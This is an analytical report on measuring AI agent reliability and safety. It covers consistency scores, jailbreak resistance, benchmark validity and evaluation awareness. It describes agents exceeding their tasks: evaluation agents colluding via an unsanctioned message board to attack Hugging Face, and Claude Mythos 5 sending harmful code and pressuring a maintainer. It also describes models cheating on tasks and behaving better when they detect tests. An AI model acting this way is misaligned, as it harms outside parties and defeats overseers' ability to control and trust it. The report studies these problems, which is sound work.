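Raising an agent's success rate on a task from 10% to 50% lowers its consistency score from 0.64 to 0, and the score doesn't return to 0.64 until the success rate reaches 90%. This scoring makes sense because people know not to give a task to an agent that always fails at it, while an agent that succeeds half the time may mislead them. However, it also means that consistency can fall as a by-product of progress.

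In these results, outcome consistency roughly falls and then rises as accuracy increases. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, has a consistency of 0.80, and one that succeeds 50.3% of the time has only 0.55. The four agents with accuracies of about 75% to 80% score between 0.81 and 0.87. On τ-bench alone, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an agent with 80.8% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65, and another that is slightly more consistent, at 0.69, but would probably be less useful to an airline because its accuracy is only 32.1%.

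Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and therefore vary more between runs. Another explanation is that the formula counts repeated failure as consistency, so a small model that fails most tasks on every run gets a high score.

Consistency is more informative when comparing agents of similar accuracy. Two agents in the combined results succeed 50.3% and 52.8% of the time, but their consistency scores are 0.55 and 0.73. The second agent more often either solves a task every time or fails it every time, so its users can learn which tasks to give it.

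An error in the preprint made consistency look worse than it was. Its formula gave a negative number for every task with mixed results, and the calculation then replaced that number with zero. An agent that succeeded in four out of five runs of a task therefore got the same score as one that succeeded in two. Outcome consistency scores ranged from about 30% to 75% in the preprint and from 55% to 87% after the correction, though the models and the GAIA set-up also changed.

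The change to GAIA is also a reason for caution about trends in accuracy. The researchers found that their agents could get the answers in several ways, including from copies of the test on public websites, and in many cases an agent had gone straight to one of these copies. The final version blocks the common ones. Some of the accuracy in the earlier results may therefore have come from looking up answers, which can also make an agent very consistent because it finds the same answer every time.

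### Rule-breaking and its severity

More accurate agents broke fewer rules. The share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67% for the least accurate agent to 99% for the most accurate, and its rank correlation with accuracy across the 15 agents was 0.84. But the most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount. This is usually a failure of competence, so it is unsurprising that better models make this mistake less often. The result is weaker evidence of whether a model obeys a rule that it understands and could easily break.

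Severity scores cover only the tasks on which an agent broke a rule, so they measure how serious the violations were, not how often the agent avoided them. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 25% on harm therefore doesn't support Kahn's description of the model as terrible at avoiding potentially catastrophic mistakes. On GAIA, the agents broke rules on at most 2% of tasks, and all 15 severity scores in the final results are exactly 0.5 or 1, so these scores probably rest on very few cases.

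Rabanser and colleagues argue that measures like theirs could have warned of known failures, such as when Replit's assistant deleted a database. They match each failure to a measure after the fact, which makes the argument plausible but doesn't test it. They also acknowledge that an agent could be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. Higher consistency would then make the agent repeat the unwanted behaviour more reliably.

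### Safeguards against misuse

Resistance to deliberate misuse has improved a great deal in some systems, but general capability doesn't seem to be the main reason. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) summarises two years of tests on more than 30 leading systems. In every system they tested, the institute's researchers found a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets a system to answer many different forbidden requests.

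The institute compared models' scores on GPQA with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. A linear fit accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, describes the trend as positive but far too small to explain the improvements the team has seen in its own work.

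The largest of these involves two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to help with biological misuse and more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, to get the second to do so. In that period, companies added several layers of protection, such as separate models that monitor conversations, and put more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. The institute attributes the progress to this work.

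The two figures are only a rough guide to the trend. The attack that broke the first system was already public, so the 10 minutes don't include the time someone spent inventing it. On the other hand, Davies says the attackers have also become more sophisticated, so the second system faced a stronger team. The institute didn't name the systems, so part of the difference may reflect differences between companies rather than change over time. Davies reports times from about 30 minutes to 5 hours for recent models from different companies.

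Differences in protection within a single system are better evidence for the role of effort, because the model's capability is the same. Davies describes a system that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated on biological weapons, and protection is strongest there. Greater capability can even make a safeguard less effective. The institute notes that an attacker may be able to converse with a capable model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand.

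In July 2026, FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, found a similar divide (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It tested four models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. All four were among the most capable models available, so a customer could not have predicted from capability which safeguards would hold.

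Net risk may not have fallen even though safeguards have improved. The institute found that a universal jailbreak gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so each successful attack on a newer, more capable system yields more useful help. The success rate on its simplified tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to obtain computing power and copy itself, also rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% in summer 2025. Even so, strong defences on the best models can delay the point at which misuse becomes easy, which gives others time to prepare.

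### Misbehaviour from one release to the next

Developers' own reports show misbehaviour falling on some measures and rising on others. The rate of overstepping in OpenAI's hacking test fell from 48% to zero in one generation with GPT-6 Astra, while Claude Mythos 5.1 did worse than its predecessor on MASK.

A test that finds no misbehaviour can also miss a problem that matters in use. If a model's true rate of misbehaviour were 1%, a developer who ran a test 300 times would still see none about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 runs without misbehaviour can't confidently rule out a rate just under 1%. Over a million similar tasks, a rate of 1% would mean 10,000 violations. Repeated tests are good at detecting a fall from 48% to almost nothing, but not at distinguishing a rare failure from one that never happens.

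Developers also choose which tests to report and may change them between releases. Independent testers can avoid this problem by using the same private questions for each release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this for 17 benchmarks and had published reports on 78 models by November 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Private questions stay out of training data, but outsiders can't check their quality.

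The tracker's reports on Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6.2 Astra are dated one day apart. A single attempt to get help with chemical weapons broke Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards 5.7% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% of the time. A rate per attempt can make a system sound safer than it is, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker learns from failures and some requests are harder than others.

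A series of released models leaves out those that companies hold back. On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

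The decision was good for customers because a safety test kept a worse model from reaching them. It is also evidence that further training does not always make models safer, since the next model in a series can be worse even on the kind of behaviour where GPT-6 Astra had just done very well. If companies release only the models that pass their safety tests, the public record will show steadier progress than the companies see internally, and this bias will be stronger the more seriously they take the tests.

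### The incidents of 2026

The UK AI Security Institute had no evidence when it wrote its *Trends Report* that models were trying to replicate themselves or hide their abilities without being told to. In 2026, agents acted far beyond their instructions in other ways, and some harmed real organisations.

In July, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents had communicated and cooperated beforehand. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation would score them. If so, trying to do well on a test led directly to a serious failure of control,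 and high scores in that evaluation would not have indicated safety.

The UK institute also had an incident during a cyber evaluation in July, when agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. Claude Mythos 5 sent harmful code to a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and had turned off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, so ordinary customers don't use the model under these conditions.

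In October, the institute published a study in which it replayed the scenario. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful. This resembles the gap between knowing a norm and acting on it, and it appeared in one of the most capable models then available.

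Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay. Their outputs also more often included statements that they were being tested. The fall in attacks may therefore partly reflect evaluation awareness rather than improved behaviour, and only improved behaviour would protect a real target.

### Why counts of incidents are not rates

It is tempting to conclude from these cases that models became less controllable in 2026. The number of reported incidents depends on much more than how models behave:

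reported incidents = agent tasks × incidents per task × share detected × share disclosed

With invented figures for two years, the result could look like this:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | 10 million | 100 million |
| Incidents per million tasks | 2 | 1 |
| Share detected | 50% | 80% |
| Share disclosed | 10% | 50% |
| Reported incidents | 1 | 40 |

Agents in the second year misbehave half as often per task, but the public hears of forty times as many incidents. Public incident counts can also hide an increase in misbehavior if companies become more secretive or agents get better at avoiding detection.

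Even the rate of incidents per task can rise without any change in an agent's tendencies, because users trust more autonomous agents with longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of overstepping its limits in any hour of work. A one-hour task then carries a risk of 0.1%, and a twenty-hour task a risk of about 2%. Whether controllability has declined therefore depends on whether it is measured per hour or per task.

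It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one event or as about 700, one for each agent that joined it. Those agents were communicating with one another, so they aren't 700 independent pieces of evidence about how often a model misbehaves.

Incidents also change the conditions for later ones. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own incident. Before resuming, it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. If it reports fewer incidents in 2027, better containment could fully explain the drop. Real-time monitoring could also raise the count by catching attempts that would previously have gone unnoticed.

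A single well-documented incident can refute a claim that something doesn't happen. The incidents recorded in 2026 refute the claim that capable models reliably stay within the limits of a test, but they don't show how common such failures are. Aviation can aim for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours because airlines know how many hours they fly. Calculating a comparable rate for AI agents would require companies to publish how long their agents work, how much they may do without approval, and what goes wrong.

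## Audits of the safety benchmarks themselves

Until companies publish how often their agents misbehave in use, most judgements of safety will be based on benchmarks. But if a safety benchmark doesn't measure the property it is named after, its correlation with capability, whether high or low, is little evidence about that property.

### Construct validity

Nobody can measure honesty directly the way they can measure height. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such an abstract quantity a construct. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct.

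Suppose a company publishes a new honesty test and runs it on many models. If the test measures honesty, models that do well on it should also do well on other honesty tests, such as MASK. This agreement is called convergent evidence. The scores should correlate less with scores on tests of other properties, such as MMLU, and this weaker correlation is called discriminant evidence. If the new test has a correlation of 0.2 with MASK and 0.85 with MMLU, it probably measures knowledge rather than honesty.

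The low correlation with MASK, another honesty test, casts doubt on whether the benchmark measures honesty. The high correlation with MMLU wouldn't be enough on its own, because more knowledgeable models might really be more honest. Even a benchmark that correlated weakly with MMLU and strongly with MASK could be wrong, since two honesty tests can agree because they share a flaw, such as treating role-play as lying.

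### Two reviews of published benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well benchmark designers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts checked those by hand and kept 445. An expert then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering what it was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its claims.

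Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers (78.2%) defined the property they wanted to measure, but experts judged nearly half of these definitions contested. About 41% of benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Definitions in alignment benchmarks were often contested, and Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example.

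The choice of questions can also undermine a test. Exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from such an exam doesn't show how a model handles awkward numbers.

The percentages are approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper. A test may also be valid even if its designers never argued that it was.

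Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks by the standards of safety engineering:

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test data | 186 | 89% |
| Only known risks with known triggers | 170 | 81% |
| Mainly pass-or-fail scoring | 166 | 79% |
| Single exchanges with a model | 143 | 68% |
| Definitions or measures based on an outside framework or standard | 79 | 38% |
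| Different levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Severity levels with a principled justification | 14 | 7% |

Some of these features are defensible. A single exchange may be enough to test whether a model repeats a stereotype, but it can't show what an agent does after hours of work. Ignoring severity is harder to defend, because risk depends on how bad a failure is as well as how often it happens. Yu and colleagues describe their counts as indications of trends, not precise measurements.

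They also show how little a refusal rate reveals about exposure to harm. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are in real use:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

For Claude 3 Haiku, their inputs give these results:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Answered, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
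| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,000 |

(The paper prints different results for the last two rows, which don't follow from its own formula.) The model refused violent requests least often, but it would answer about six times as many sexual requests as violent ones because users send far more of them. The estimate assumes that real requests are as easy to refuse as those in the test, and it doesn't account for severity, even though eleven bad answers about self-harm may matter more than thousands of sexual stories.

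Models from different companies can get the same benchmark score but pose different net risks. Yu and colleagues tested models on conversations with teenagers about suicide attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate replies 12.5% of the time, but the estimated burden of potential harm was 14 times as large for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because many more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate rests on rough assumptions about usage.

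### A high score without any judgement

These reviews count design weaknesses without showing how much they change the results. Wang and colleagues investigated this by running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each record safe or unsafe. In InjecAgent and AgentDojo, the model acts as an agent and encounters instructions that an attacker has planted. AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks and measures how much of them it completes. Only five models completed AgentDojo, too few to support any conclusion.

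R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model labels "unsafe":

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Now consider a program that labels every record "unsafe" without reading it. It catches every unsafe record, so its recall is 1. If a share π of the records is unsafe, its precision is π, which gives:

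F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program's F1 is 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, from 0.30 to 0.57, although all five distinguished safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly classified 97% of the safe records, more than any other model, but its F1 of 0.702 is only 0.012 higher than the program's.

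F1 is less misleading when unsafe records are rare. If they made up 5% of the test, a program that labels every record unsafe would have an F1 of only 0.095. Balanced accuracy is a better measure for R-Judge, which has nearly equal numbers of safe and unsafe records. It averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records that a model labels correctly, so the program would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

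The scoring rule also affects whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Across 20 models, the rank correlation with MMLU was +0.76 for F1 and +0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 for the share of safe records that a model labelled safe. That last measure has the opposite weakness, because a program that always answers "safe" would get a perfect score.

Ranking models by refusal rate has the same problem as F1, because it favors a model that refuses every request. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biological research prompts. Kimi K2.6 refused most often but scored near zero on Youden's J, which is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. Grok 4.20 scored higher on this measure than Claude Opus 4.7 while refusing about half as often.

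### Different tests, different rankings

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and each benchmark ranked them differently. Here are five of them, with scores from 0 to 1 and higher scores safer:

| Model | Recognises safe records (R-Judge) | Resists planted instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoids completing harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
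| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it labelled 96% of the safe records as unsafe. Its success on AgentHarm may partly reflect incompetence, since an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Its InjecAgent score is also uncertain because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Counting the invalid ones as failures would lower the score from 0.32 to 0.12, and counting them as successes would raise it to 0.74.

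When Wang and colleagues resampled the items, the rankings within each benchmark hardly changed, so the choice of questions doesn't fully explain the disagreement between benchmarks. The benchmarks measure different behaviours, so all three could be valid for their own purposes. But a developer who picks a model by its "agent safety" score on one benchmark could choose one of the worst models on another.

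### What small samples do to correlations

Among 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between how many safe records a model recognised on R-Judge and how well it did on AgentHarm. They had initially found an apparent trade-off among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

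This is roughly what chance would produce. If two scores are unrelated, seven independent models will still give a correlation of 0.64 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in seven. The next table gives the size that a rank correlation must reach before chance alone would produce it no more than about 5% of the time:

| Models | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.65 |
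| 18 | 0.47 |
| 26 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 0.31 |

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models in 2024. In a sample of that size, correlations of about 0.8 between capability and tests such as ETHICS and TruthfulQA are far too high to be chance. But the correlation for rule-following under attack was 0.16, so the true correlation could easily be zero or moderately positive.

HearsayBench reports a correlation of 0.16 between feasible and safe advice across eight models. With so few models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a weak correlation like this can't show that safety is independent of capability.

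The thresholds are also too low, because models from the same developer aren't independent. When researchers calculate many correlations, some can pass by chance. Among Wang and colleagues' first nine models, MMLU scores had a correlation of 0.85 with recognising safe records on R-Judge, well beyond what chance would usually produce, but the correlation was only 0.16 with 20 models.

### Capability and other measures of behaviour

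Wang and colleagues also compared the models' knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, with three kinds of behaviour outside the four benchmarks: success at customer-service tasks, resistance to jailbreaks, and how often models avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. They later added newer models to the last two comparisons, which concern safety.

| Behaviour | Correlation with knowledge, original models | Correlation with knowledge, expanded group |
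|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | Not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaking | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

These data don't establish that more knowledgeable models are more willing to blackmail people. The original correlation of −0.44 suggests that they are, but its 95% interval runs from −0.85 to +0.09. The interval for the expanded group runs from −0.54 to +0.22, and the correlation among the 19 new models alone was +0.07. The data also don't show that the relation is different among newer models, because the interval for the change includes zero.

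The contrast between the first two rows is better supported. On the 20 original models with both results, the correlations with knowledge differed by 1.00, with an interval from 0.49 to 1.48. Models with higher knowledge scores tended to do better on the customer-service tasks but were no more likely to avoid blackmail. Wang and colleagues couldn't repeat this comparison on the newer models because they hadn't rerun the customer-service tasks.

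The study found convergent evidence for AgentHarm. After adjusting for knowledge, its scores had a correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which makes sense because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests. The interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, and could include zero if two models without valid AgentHarm results had done very well. None of the three safety scores had a clear relation to task success after the same adjustment. But with so few models, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.6 or stronger, so the lack of a clear relation is weak evidence that the tests measure something distinct from agents' general competence.

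Comparing models from the same developer removes some of the confounding by safety effort:

| Developer | Models | Knowledge and avoiding blackmail or leaking | Knowledge and resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | +0.59 | +0.64 |
| Anthropic | 5 | +0.71 | +0.67 |
| Qwen | 5 | −0.90 | +0.80 |
| Google | 4 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| Meta | 4 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Mistral | 4 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
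| Weighted average | | −0.14 | +0.26 |

The averages are close to zero, but capability could still make a difference within some companies. The results vary widely, and most are nearly meaningless on their own. With only four models, a random ordering produces a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in twelve.

Differences between developers are easier to see. Among models with similar knowledge scores, o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaking 99% of the time, Grok 4.3 70% and DeepSeek-V3 19%. This fits the evidence from honesty tests and jailbreaks that training matters more than capability, although the study doesn't show which part of a company's training is responsible.

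All these results are exploratory. Wang and colleagues planned each stage after seeing the previous one and ran each model only once per benchmark. Their knowledge measure also leaves out planning and tool use, so it may miss the capabilities that matter most for an agent.

### Contamination

A test becomes less informative once its questions or answers enter a model's training data. Bean and colleagues note that this can happen even if developers act in good faith. Models did significantly worse on new problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, than on the originals, probably because their training data included some of the originals. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists such contamination, leaked solutions and weak answer checks among the reasons to doubt agent benchmark scores.

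Contamination can distort correlations too. If some developers' training data contain both a capability test and a safety test, their models will do better on both, and the two scores will appear related. Keeping the test questions private reduces this risk. Bean and colleagues also recommend placing a distinctive string of characters in the test files, so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data.

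### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, even on a test it has never seen. If it then behaves better than it does in use, its safety score will be too high.

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the models. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked questions such as whether a user or an evaluator would benefit from the answer. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

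A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted, so its score when asked is roughly an upper limit on what it notices by itself. This limit assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. The results also depend on the method. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, and all the models rated conversations with Claude as more realistic than those with GPT or Gemini models.

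Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested, but this misses any awareness the model doesn't put into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared such remarks with the internal activations of six open models. They found a direction in the activations that partly separated test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. But on prompts from MASK, between 94% and 99.8% of replies contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which replies did.

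The models may have noticed the tests without saying so, or the signal may have reflected the style of the prompts. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found good reason to suspect style. When they used prompts whose format no longer revealed their purpose, the AUROC of Gemma 2 9B's answers fell from 0.68 to 0.51 and that of Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.64 to 0.49. These models had apparently learned what a benchmark question looks like rather than to understand that someone is testing them. However, the internal signals that the paper measured persisted after rewriting, so style doesn't explain everything.

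### Does awareness rise with capability?

Awareness probably rises with capability, but not simply because models get larger. Li and colleagues found that each company's newest model had the highest AUROC of that company's models. Google's gain was large, from 0.76 to 0.87, but OpenAI's rise from 0.80 to 0.83 between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 is smaller than the differences the choice of questions can cause.

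Across 37 open models, Nayan and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in size was associated with an AUROC only about 0.07 higher. Training a model to follow instructions raised AUROC by between 0.05 and 0.17, while training it to reason produced no reliable gain. The best of these models scored 0.71, compared with 0.82 for people on the same kind of task.

Mentions of being tested have also become more common in model outputs. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports them in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because such mentions were too frequent for the results to be reliable.

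### How far awareness could inflate safety scores

Suppose that a model notices a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves at its usual rate in the rest. Then:

usual rate = measured rate / (1 − a)

If a model misbehaves in 2% of tests, but never in the 15% it notices are tests, its usual rate of misbehavior is about 2.4%, a small correction. If it notices 80%, the usual rate is 10%. The correction could be larger still if the model is especially good at noticing the tests in which it would otherwise misbehave.

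Awareness could also create a correlation between capability and measured safety. If two models both misbehave 20% of the time except when they detect a test, and the weaker one detects 10% of tests while the stronger one detects 60%, their measured rates of misbehavior are 18% and 8%. The stronger model looks much safer but behaves no better in use. The same doubt applies to the newer Claude models' better results in the UK institute's replay of its July incident.

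Experiments confirm that models' awareness of being tested can change their behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how researchers suppressed features inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that respond to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in their answers in almost every case. Most of the models had shown little sign of awareness without that note, so the experiment shows that awareness can reduce bias but doesn't establish how much it had distorted the original results.

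Bharadwaj describes a study by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute. The study found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this inflates their measured safety.

Other results are less consistent. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and found that they complied 18.0% of the time. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added instead that the situation was real. It seems more likely that the models become cautious after any such remark than that they try to impress the grader.

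Awareness of being tested can even make a model look less safe. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there seem to be no real consequences. The effect may also depend on the test's apparent purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with risky requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of its limits. Therefore, no single correction can turn a test score into an estimate of behaviour in use.

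More realistic tests partly address the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute simulated a coding agent's workplace inside an AI company, models considered much less often whether they were being tested. However, in a later evaluation of whether models would sabotage safety research, the institute found that every model it tested could reliably distinguish the test scenarios from real use when asked.

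## How the choice of evaluation target shapes judgements of progress

Even a sound safety test has little effect on what researchers call progress if they mainly compare models by other scores. For most of the field's recent history, they have compared models by accuracy. That habit needs no defence if accuracy is the best single sign of a good model, but if the habit reflects a choice about what to value, that choice can make a line of research seem to advance or stall.

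### How a type of model brings in its own standards

Dotan and Milli (2020) defend the second view in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*. Their case study is the rise of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers and is the basis of current language models.

Researchers commit themselves to a type of model, such as neural networks or decision trees. Someone committed to neural networks works on the problems that networks handle badly and tries to solve them by changing the network's details rather than replacing it. Companies and universities then supply what networks need, including large datasets, specialised chips and software.

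Dotan and Milli compare this with two accounts of science. Thomas Kuhn held that scientists spend most of their time extending and refining an accepted framework, which he called a paradigm. Imre Lakatos described research programmes, in which scientists protect their central hypotheses by revising secondary ones. An astronomer whose prediction fails will suspect the telescope before giving up Newton's laws, and a researcher whose network fails may likewise conclude that it needed more data. Dotan and Milli acknowledge that the parallel is imperfect, because a type of model is not a theory about the world.

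Dotan and Milli argue that a type of model rises to prominence together with the evaluation standards that favour it. Neural networks usually need more data than older methods, so an older method may do better with a thousand training examples and a neural network with a million. Which comparison matters depends on how much data and computing power a method ought to use, and people committed to different methods will disagree about that. Dotan and Milli borrow an example from Lakatos. Experiments on refraction would have favoured Newton's early theory of light, and experiments on interference would have favoured Huygens's, so the choice of decisive experiment largely determined which theory won.

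Kuhn claimed, more radically, that followers of different paradigms mean different things by the same words and in a sense observe different worlds. Philosophers have heavily criticised this claim. Dotan and Milli need only the milder claim that the two sides have no agreed standard of success.

Finally, they argue that the standards carry social and political values. If researchers ignore the cost of computation, they give no weight to the energy used and favour organisations that can afford a lot of computation. If researchers assume that huge datasets are available, they give little weight to the privacy of the people whose data they collect. Accuracy also carries values, since people disagree about what a model may use to achieve it. In the United States, for example, a lender may not reject applicants for being single, even if the data show that single people repay less often.

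### The 2012 ImageNet contest

From 2010 to 2017, ImageNet's organisers held a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses for each photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong. Nobody entered a deep learning model in the first two years, when the best error rate was 25.8%. AlexNet, the only deep learning entry in 2012, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014, nearly all the entries used deep learning.

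AlexNet's win does not by itself explain why researchers switched to neural networks, because earlier wins had not caused a switch. Dotan and Milli point out that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team won four computer vision contests with neural networks between May 2011 and September 2012, the last only ten days before AlexNet's victory. Neural networks had also produced promising results in speech recognition.

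Dotan and Milli think that ImageNet had more influence partly because it was so large. The 2010 contest used 1,461,406 images. PASCAL VOC, a better-established contest that had hosted ImageNet as a side event, used 19,737 images in 20 categories that year. When ImageNet's creators first described it in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would attempt thousands of categories before handling one well. After 2012, many researchers took the value of large datasets for granted. The computing power used to train leading models, which had been doubling about every two years, began to double about every three and a half months. AlexNet's developers wrote that their results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets.

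This shows that the method and the standard gained influence together, but researchers also had good reason to be more impressed by ImageNet. One earlier contest involved outlining cell membranes in microscope images, and winning it is weaker evidence about vision in general than winning on 1,000 categories of photograph. A researcher with no attachment to neural networks could have drawn the same distinction. The case better supports the narrower claim that, because the contest ignored how much data and computation a method needed, AlexNet's win could not show that neural networks were the better choice for people with little of either.

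### A ranking that depends on the weights

The same difficulty arises whenever two methods are good at different things. Suppose that method A scores 92 on accuracy and 40 on robustness, while method B scores 85 and 60. If accuracy gets a weight w and robustness gets the rest, the overall score is:

w × accuracy + (1 − w) × robustness

| Weight on accuracy | Method A | Method B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
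| 50% | 66.0 | 72.5 | B |
| 70% | 76.4 | 77.5 | B |
| 80% | 81.6 | 80.0 | A |
| 100% | 92.0 | 85.0 | A |

A is 7 points ahead on accuracy and 20 points behind on robustness. If accuracy has weight w and robustness has weight 1 − w, A leads overall only when 7w is greater than 20(1 − w), which requires w to be above 20/27, or about 74%. A leaderboard that shows only accuracy gives it a weight of 100%, usually without anyone having argued for that weight.

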